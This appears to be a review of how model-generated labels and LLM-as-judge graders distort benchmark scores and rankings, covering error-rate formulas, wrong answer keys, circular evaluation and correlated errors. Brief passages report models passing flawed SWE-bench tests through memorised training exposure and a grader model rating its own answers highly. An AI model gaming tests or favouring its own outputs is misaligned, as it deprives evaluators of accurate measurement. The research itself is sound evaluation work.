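Even a labeller that can use later parts of a recording would miss an object that none of the car's sensors picked up. Some labels also remain too difficult to automate. For the KITScenes dataset, according to *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026), people checked automatic labels for traffic signs but mapped the lanes themselves, because automatic labelling of maps was not reliable enough.

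### From class labels to whole tests

The simplest label a model can supply is a class, such as "social" for a sentence or "person" for part of a picture. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compares vision models with human labellers on 620 frames of indoor scenes. One model, SAM3, found 88 to 98% of the people, depending on the scene. In the most crowded scene, though, it marked 3,596 people where the human labellers had marked 2,128, and only 52% of its marks were right. Those labels are a good first draft for people to correct, because deleting a false mark is easier than finding a missed person, but they would be a poor reference for evaluating other models.

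A model can grade a longer output with a single pass or fail, or check it against a list of rubric items, each stating something a good answer should do. A bad item produces bad grades however carefully the grader applies it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports finding a bad item in a set of contract-review tests. It required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, so every sensible answer failed.

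Models can also write the items. Researchers who evaluate long reports often use "nuggets", short facts that a good report should contain. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes nuggets as question-and-answer pairs. A language model summarises each relevant document and writes one to six pairs from the summary. The pipeline then merges questions that mean the same thing, so "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one nugget that accepts either 305 feet or 93 metres. It removes implausible answers, records whether a report must give all the remaining answers or just one, and keeps the 20 most important nuggets for each topic.

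Li and colleagues ranked report-writing systems with these nuggets and compared the rankings with human-based ones using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.734 against rankings based on human-written nuggets, or about 87% of pairs in the same order, so the nuggets were a fairly good substitute for human ones. It fell to 0.505, or about 75% of pairs, when the fully automatic evaluation was compared with rankings for which people had also checked the reports.

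A model can also write a whole test. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write 154 datasets on topics such as political views and willingness to be shut down. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. Lee and Kim describe a later test, ESGenius, for which models drafted questions from published reporting standards and experts then checked and revised them. Some tests of behaviour now use conversations instead of fixed questions. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, has one model hold simulated conversations with the evaluated system and another score the transcripts. Checking individual questions can't reveal what the model left out, and a model may write tests that favour it.

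### How closely model labels match human ones

Models can be very good at marking answers to factual questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers from four models and matched human annotators on 90 to 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. On average, it scored the models only 1.4 percentage points higher than the annotators did.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found nearly as high a rate of agreement, 88.3%, between a grader marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and people marking the same answers with the official ones to refer to. But almost all the grader's errors were in the same direction. It tended to reject correct but vague answers, so it accepted 62.1% of all the answers, while people accepted 72.0%.

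Results for harmful output vary much more. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person on whether each of 185 responses gave usable harmful help. The person labelled the responses without seeing the model's verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested older models on 534 items, most of them about harmful or otherwise unwanted output. The best grader, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.96. Each study used only one human labeller, so neither result shows how far a second person would have agreed.

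*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The study used several attacks to push four models into answering harmful requests, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs, four specialised safety graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

Part of the explanation is that people labelled only outputs that a fifth automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and they judged 5,205 of these to be harmless. This filter removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the graders' accuracy on all outputs would probably be much higher. The graders were also smaller, specialised models. Biskupski and Kleber found that models of this type did worse on average than an ordinary language model of similar size, so the result may not apply to a current general model with good instructions.

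The hard cases still matter, because an attack can generate thousands of outputs and count as successful if the grader flags just one. A panel of graders might not help, because their errors can overlap. One grader's accuracy fell to 17% on items that the other three all got wrong. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

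*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were poor graders of medical advice. In the study, 149 doctors compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the last three also graded the answers. These graders generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. Kendall's tau between their rankings and the doctors' was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. A panel of models scored −0.07.

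These correlations are rough. Each is an average over five criteria, and each criterion ranked only four systems, so swapping two neighbouring systems changes tau by about 0.33. The doctors also disagreed with each other a lot, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.38 depending on the criterion. OpenEvidence, which the doctors rated best, sent out the survey, although the doctors did not know which system wrote each answer.

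When people disagree a lot, a model grader can look as good as a person without being very accurate. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, whose scores correlated at 0.57 with each other. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. This result helped to make model graders popular.

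Later research has made that result look less impressive. Norman and colleagues' best kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.51 (see the first section). *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a common way of comparing models with people favours the models. Researchers often compare a model with the median of several people's scores, in which individual quirks tend to cancel out, but compare each person only with other individuals.

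He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, on ratings of code summaries, notes explaining code changes, and code readability. On all three tasks, the best graders from the original studies agreed less well with the median than people did. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not consistently better than those older graders.

A model may also apply a different standard from people while ranking outputs in a somewhat similar order. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert score for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of 1,600 summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' median on 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, and when they differed from it, they usually scored lower. A program that gave every summary a 5 would have matched the experts' median on 86% but couldn't have ranked the summaries,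 whereas the models' scores before rounding correlated modestly with the experts' rankings.

### Ground truth that is part human and part model

The reference labels in such comparisons are sometimes partly machine-made. Wahi's study includes a test of how well a model can rate the quality of code in 54 directories on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39. Its error on those 39 could well be larger, because the 0.3 comes from the directories used for tuning.

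Mixing labellers makes the results hard to interpret. One grader exactly matched the reference score on 80% of the 15 directories but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the 39 that the model had scored. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, because the grader's instructions had been tuned on the 15. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but the other 39 also had a different labeller, so some mismatches could be errors in the reference scores.

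The same problem affects Wahi's attempts to improve the grader. Four rounds of changes to its instructions lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking it to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Most of this agreement is with another model's scores. All of Wahi's graders belong to one model family, and if the model that scored the 39 directories does too, some of the improvement may only mean that the grader now scores more like a related model.

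Wahi discloses the arrangement and explains that the alternative was no benchmark. But the paper later calls the directories "expert-labeled repositories", so someone who read only that passage would mistake 39 model-made scores for human ones.

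## How labelling errors change scores and rankings

A grader gives some of its "correct" marks to outputs that really are correct and some to outputs that are wrong. If a share θ of a system's outputs are correct, the grader accepts a share q1 of them, which adds θ × q1 to the measured score. The other 1 − θ are wrong, and the grader mistakenly accepts a share 1 − q0 of those. The measured score is therefore

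p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The grader in the earlier 20-output example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of the outputs were correct, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the measured score of 60%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that the formula is classical. Medical researchers use it to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to the share who have it.

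The same grader can score one system too high and another too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through an example of a grader with these error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

| True score | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

As a system improves, the grader has fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake and more right answers to reject by mistake. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, then at a true score of 75% each kind of mistake affects 7.5% of outputs, and the two cancel out in the score.

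### Equal error rates shrink differences

The formula can also be written with Youden's J:

p = J·θ + (1 − q0)

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, the 1 − q0 at the end is the same for all of them and disappears when we subtract one score from another. The measured gap between systems A and B is then

pA − pB = J × (θA − θB)

If J is above 0, the better system still scores higher, but its measured lead is the true lead multiplied by J, which is 0.6 for the grader above.

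A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from luck. Random error in a score falls with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items. The number needed grows roughly as 1/J². *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same factor for comparisons between two models.

Suppose two systems have true scores of 50% and 55%, and a researcher wants the gap to be at least twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). With perfect labels, this takes about 800 outputs from each system. With the grader above, it takes about 2,100. With a grader whose J is 0.3, it takes roughly eleven times as many as with perfect labels.

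### Rare violations and false alarms

Safety evaluations often measure rare events. Suppose that system A breaks a safety policy in 1% of its outputs and system B in 2%. A grader detects violations with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, so its J is 0.87. For 10,000 outputs from each system, the expected results are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 200 |
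| Real violations that the grader flags | 90 | 180 |
| Safe outputs that the grader flags | 297 | 294 |
| Measured violation rate | 3.9% | 4.7% |

False alarms make up 77% of the flags for system A and 62% of those for system B. B breaks the policy twice as often as A, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher. A system that never broke the policy would still have a measured rate of 3%.

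The gap has shrunk only slightly, from 1 percentage point to 0.87. The ratio between the two systems' rates is misleading because the grader adds nearly 3 points of false alarms to each. False alarms also add random variation, so the 1/J² rule underestimates the number of outputs needed here. Under that rule, the researcher would need about 1.3 times as many as with perfect labels, but the real figure is about 3.7 times (4,400 per system instead of 1,200).

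When violations are rare, improving specificity helps much more than improving sensitivity. If the grader caught every violation but raised as many false alarms as before, the measured rates would be 4.0% and 4.9%. If it still missed a tenth of violations but had a specificity of 0.997, the measured rates would be 1.2% and 2.1%, close to the true rates.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each grader looks for one type of failure, such as a factual error or an answer that does a pupil's work for them. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were for real failures.

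The team rewrote the instructions so that graders ignore borderline cases, and chose the best model for each type of failure. Most of the graders now judge a case several times and flag it only if it fails every time. The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures. They also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set, but the team had designed those to be unmistakable, so the stricter rules may still miss subtler ones.

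Some published safety graders have much higher error rates than the one in the table. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how systems respond to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Its panel of graders missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If these rates applied to every system, a system that never responded harmfully would have a measured harmful-response rate of 38%, and one that responded harmfully 20% of the time would have a measured rate of 47%.

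The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference, which is meant to offset some of the error that the systems share. This is reasonable if the graders make similar mistakes on every system, but it can't remove errors that affect some systems more than others.

### Different error rates for different systems

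*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each produce harmful responses half the time. A grader labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it measures their rates of harmful responses as 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.6 for both, so neither accuracy nor J would show that the grader makes different errors on the two systems.

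This can happen when a system has an unusual style. The paper cites an earlier study whose graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define the judge bias for a system as its measured score minus its true score:

judge bias = p − θ = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

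Judge bias is the share of outputs that the grader wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The measured gap between two systems' scores is wrong by exactly the difference between their judge biases, so it is accurate if the biases are equal. In the example above, the judge bias is −4 points for one system and +10 for the other, which creates a gap of 14 points between two equally safe systems.

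A grader that agrees closely with gold labels can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose it agrees with the gold labels on a share r of a system's outputs and is wrong about the other 1 − r. The system's score is too high by 1 − r if every mistake is a false acceptance, and too low by 1 − r if every mistake is a false rejection. Dorner and colleagues prove that both extremes are possible, provided that the system has enough wrong outputs to accept or enough right outputs to reject. If r is the same for both systems, the worst case raises the weaker system's score by 1 − r and lowers the better system's score by the same amount. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r).

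Dorner and colleagues put agreement between model graders and experts on MT-Bench at 85%. That level of agreement on each of two systems guarantees that the grader ranks them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Suppose system A has a true score of 80% and system B has 55%. If the grader wrongly rejects 15% of A's outputs and wrongly accepts 15% of B's, A scores 65% and B scores 70%. Leading models are often only a few points apart, and guaranteeing the correct order for a gap of 2 points would require agreement above 99% on both models.

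This is a worst case, and a real grader's mistakes usually cancel out to some extent. But Dorner and colleagues also found large changes in ranking on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They replaced the answer key with Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, and used them to rank the ten models that had scored best on the real key. They saw similar disruption when they used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, to rank Claude Sonnet and a series of imaginary models made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. A model loses credit whenever it is right and the grader is wrong, which can even reverse a ranking.

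Fiedler measured the effect with graders that read a model's reasoning. Two of these graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen is ahead.

| Subject | True lead | Lead measured by Mistral Large | Lead measured by Gemma 4 |
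|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

Five of the eight comparisons put the wrong model ahead. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. That difference in sensitivity is enough to explain nearly all the error in the measured lead. Gemma 4 made almost the same mistake, so using it as a second judge wouldn't have helped. The two accurate results were partly luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models' scores, but by similar amounts.

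Fiedler's graders had a harder task than most. They saw neither a reference answer nor the letter of the model's final choice, which Fiedler had removed. They had to judge whether the reasoning was sound enough to lead to the right answer. If a model chose correctly after poor reasoning, rejecting its response counted as a grading error. Graders that could see the final choice and the right answer would probably do better. Still, these results show that a difference in error rates can easily outweigh a real difference of a few points.

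Error rates can also vary between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to detect invented facts. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on 288 responses. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, although each figure came from fewer than 40 responses and the variation could be chance.

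In a larger test, which gave clearer evidence of a problem, Crayton compared two follow-up prompts on the same 300 pairs of model and question. One prompt asked the model to reconsider, and the other expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Under the scorer's labels, the expression of confidence raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points. When a separate model labelled the same responses, the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. A third model's labels also gave 2.3. No people labelled these responses, so the true effect remains uncertain, but a researcher who relied on the scorer because of its high F1 would have reported an effect about four times as large as the other models' labels gave.

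A grader can also change over time. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind the factual accuracy grader cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues found that the products had not become worse.

### Wrong answer keys

Every system is scored against the same wrong answer keys, whereas a grader's mistakes can differ from one system to another. If 50 of a test's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. In general, if a share w of the keys are wrong, such a system scores 1 − w.

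Weaker systems lose points too. If they rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, and the questions with wrong keys are no easier or harder than the rest, their measured scores are about (1 − w) × θ, where w is the share of questions with wrong keys and θ is the true score. If 5% of the keys are wrong, true scores of 90% and 85% become 85.5% and 80.8%. The order is unchanged and the gap is only slightly smaller.

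Labelling errors do the most damage among the highest-scoring systems. A system with a true score of 98% would fail about 69 of the 1,000 questions, but only 20 of these would be real mistakes. The other 49 would be right answers that the key marks wrong. Further progress would be hard to see, and the order of the best systems could depend on how they happened to answer a few faulty questions.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened in tests of whether a system can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. Three dictionary experts reviewed suspicious items in a benchmark that earlier researchers had corrected. Their review led to 211 more label changes and the removal of 56 unanswerable items. The best models now score around 95%, and the top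 three model families are too close to separate statistically.

For systems that are further apart, wrong answer keys usually affect scores more than rankings. If two systems both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they both lose a point and the gap between them stays the same. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests this on a task where models predict how quickly a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. It simulated errors in 15% of the answer keys and compared 45 pairs of models. Treating the errors as independent for each model, instead of shared, overstated uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

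In two real benchmarks, correcting the labels also changed accuracy more than rankings. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. The models' error counts changed considerably, but their ranking stayed roughly the same. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines a set of pictures chosen because earlier models had failed on them, a method that also tends to collect pictures with wrong labels. When the scoring accepted answers from a relabelled version as well as the original ones, the accuracy of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

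Rankings are less reliable if some systems repeat the errors in the answer key. In the 1,000-question test, suppose a system correctly answers 920 of the 950 questions with correct keys and matches the wrong key on 40 of the other 50. It scores 96%, which is higher than the perfect system's 95%, although its true score is at most 93%.

A system might match a wrong label because it has learned the same mistake, as the larger models studied by Northcutt and colleagues seem to have done. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 13% of the best model's answers that were originally marked correct named something that was not in the picture but matched the wrong label.

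OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes errors in a set of 500 programming tasks, where software tests serve as the answer key. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function with a specific name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code that used a different name. A system that had seen those tests during training might know the name and pass.

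That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set. If their tests rejected every correct solution that did not happen to meet the hidden requirements, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The real limit is probably a little higher, because a flawed test may still accept some correct solutions. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so it was close to that limit.

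GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the real software had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the instructions for some tasks. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

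Wrong answer keys can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that reused their questions. Some errors appeared in many generated variants of the same question. A system that has memorised one of these wrong answers could get credit for it several times, and averaging its scores across the benchmarks would not remove the error.

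## What makes an evaluation circular

In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026), Laura Dietz gives an example of a circular evaluation. BM25 is a classic search method that ranks documents by keywords. Suppose researchers count a document as relevant to a search only if BM25 ranks it in the top 20. BM25 then gets a perfect score, however poor its results are. Another search engine might return 20 documents that readers find more useful, but it scores only 60% if 12 of them are in BM25's top 20.

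An evaluation is circular to the extent that the errors in its labels depend on the evaluated system's own outputs or errors. In Dietz's example the dependence is complete, because every useless document that BM25 returns is mislabelled in BM25's favour. Most real cases are milder. For instance, a grader might score answers that resemble its own slightly too high.

The effect is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions. A system's answer matches the label when both are right, but also when both are wrong, so

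measured score = 1 − labeller's error rate − system's error rate + 2 × share of items on which both are wrong

Two labellers with the same error rate can give a system very different scores, because the score rises with the number of errors that the labeller and the system share. If their errors are independent, they overlap only as often as chance predicts.

Circularity is different from random label noise. Dorner and colleagues tested random noise on MMLU with a simulated labeller that gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. The ranking of the models barely changed. Labels from Llama 3 70B were more accurate but disrupted the ranking, because Llama's mistakes were not random.

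Circularity is also different from training on test data, where a system has already seen the questions or answers. The answer key may still be correct then, and researchers can solve the problem by writing new questions, but this doesn't solve circularity if the same labeller supplies the new answers. The two problems can occur together, as when a system has memorised a wrong answer key.

A third problem is optimising against a known metric, which means adjusting a system to raise its score. This can cause circularity, because a system trained to score well with a particular grader may learn to make the mistakes that the grader marks as correct. Circularity can also occur without optimisation, as it did when BM25 got its perfect score without any adjustment.

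### When the better system scores lower

Dorner and colleagues prove that a circular evaluation can completely reverse a ranking. Their proof applies to yes-or-no questions when every system is right wherever the labeller is right, and on some other items too. If the labeller's answers serve as the answer key, the best system gets the lowest score.

The proof takes two steps. Where the labeller is right, every system is right as well, so every system gets the point. Where the labeller is wrong, a system that gives the right answer disagrees with the key and loses the point, while a system that is wrong must agree with the key, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The measured score is therefore

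measured score = labeller's accuracy + (1 − true score)

Each improvement in the true score lowers the measured score by the same amount.

Suppose a labeller is right on 80 of 100 items. System A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and system B on those 80 and 15 more. The last column of the table shows the expected scores from an unrelated labeller that is also right 80% of the time but makes its errors at random.

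| | True score | Score from this labeller | Score from an unrelated labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller itself | 80 | 100 | 68 |
| System A | 85 | 95 | 71 |
| System B | 95 | 85 | 77 |
| A perfect system | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The unrelated labeller shrinks the differences but keeps the order. The related one puts the perfect system last and itself first.

Real systems are rarely right everywhere the labeller is right, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a better classifier tends to be better on most individual items. The reversal can also happen without the full assumption. On yes-or-no items, a system that corrects an error loses a point if the labeller makes the same error, and gains one if the labeller is right. An improved system will therefore score lower than its predecessor if more than half of the errors it corrects are also the labeller's errors.

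With more than two possible answers, a system and a labeller can give different wrong answers to the same item, which weakens the effect. Suppose the 100 items have four options each, and that when a system and the labeller are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. System A then scores 89 and system B scores 83, so the order is still reversed. If neither system ever chose the same wrong answer as the labeller, both would score 80.

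Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice results. They used one model's answers as the answer key, scored the other models against it, and repeated this with several models as the labeller. With each labeller, the scores tended to be too high for models weaker than the labeller, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones.

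### Camera positions from a related algorithm

Circularity was a problem in computer vision before language models became common labellers. In visual relocalisation, a program uses a photograph of a known place to work out where the camera was and which way it was pointing. People can't judge this by eye to the nearest centimetre, so most benchmarks use a reference algorithm's output as the answer key.

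For 7Scenes, a popular set of indoor scenes, the reference algorithm used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each surface. It tracked the camera by fitting these measurements to a 3D model of the room. In *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021) computed a second answer key using structure from motion, which finds the same distinctive points in many ordinary photographs and adjusts the estimated camera positions until the points line up.

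They then scored six methods against each key, counting an answer as correct if it was within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. Active Search, a classical method that uses the same type of image feature as their structure-from-motion software, rose from last place on the original key (68.7%) to first place on the new one (98.5%). The depth-based version of DSAC*, a neural-network method, had led on the original key with 94.7%. It scored almost the same on the new key, 95.3%, but dropped into the bottom two because the other methods' scores had risen so much.

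Brachmann and colleagues checked whether the new key was more accurate, which could explain the result, and found neither key clearly better. The new key was better at lining up points across photographs and the original was better at lining up the depth measurements, so each was better by the measure that its own algorithm had optimised.

They also made an intermediate key by adjusting the original positions of the test photographs to reduce the error that structure from motion minimises. Active Search's score rose to 79.5%, while the score of the depth-based DSAC* fell slightly to 93.2%. This is good evidence that much of the change came from resemblance to the reference algorithm.

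The keys differed by only centimetres, so a person checking them by eye would probably not notice the difference. Nobody has the true positions, so nobody can say which ranking is right. Brachmann and colleagues suggest scoring methods against several keys, comparing only methods that are equally similar to the reference algorithm, or using a tolerance loose enough that the choice of key makes no difference. The version of DSAC* that works without depth measurements never came first, but it did well on every key, which is arguably better evidence of quality than coming first on only one.

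### Degrees of dependence

A language model that supplies labels can be connected to the evaluated system in several ways. These are listed roughly from the closest connection to the loosest:

- The labeller and the evaluated system are the same model, so a misconception that produces a wrong answer is likely to make the labeller accept it too.
- They belong to the same family, and usually share a design and much of their training.
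- The evaluated system was trained on text that the labeller wrote, even if a different company built it.
- They have no direct connection but learned from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the web.

Training on a labeller's outputs can be a stronger connection than its place in the list suggests. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o and another copy on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then had a GPT judge and a Gemini judge compare the two copies' answers, and measured how much each judge favoured the copy trained on its own model family's answers. Suppose the GPT judge gives the GPT-trained copy a win rate of 60% and the Gemini judge gives it 40%. The average is 50%, and the GPT judge's figure is a fifth higher than that, so its bias is 20%. The published score is the average of the two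 judges' biases.

| Who wrote the training answers | Average bias |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A small model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The bias was nearly as large when the judge's answers had first passed through another small model, but much smaller when a different model from the same company was the judge. These figures come from one small model and one pair of companies. Other pairs can behave differently, and with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the bias was close to zero.

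Much of this dependence seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a more neutral style, the bias between GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a model trained on their own text, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer isn't a useful test. Outsiders often can't check the connection from public records either, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

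### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a labeller from another company removes the closest connections between the labeller and the model being evaluated, but the two still share many errors. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

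Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake, though these question sets probably have too few wrong keys to explain such a large effect. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others.

After controlling for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Models' names don't always show whether they make similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

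*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Using a different model can make errors less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates on four datasets. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.60. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models.

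*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from a different study and a surprising event gives almost every forecaster an error in the same direction.

Shared errors also limit panels of graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

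independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Still, three other datasets gave similar results, with 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also found that 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3% of items. This was more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, and the excess remained when the panel had only one model per company.

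Choosing a labeller from a different family may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared errors = e1 × e2 + r × √(e1(1 − e1)) × √(e2(1 − e2))

Here e1 and e2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead lowers it to 6.3%.

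Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors didn't fall at all.

Comparing what models write may be a better way to find independent models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well two models' responses compressed together. Responses with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but groups of five models chosen this way made about a tenth fewer wrong majority decisions than other groups of similar ability.

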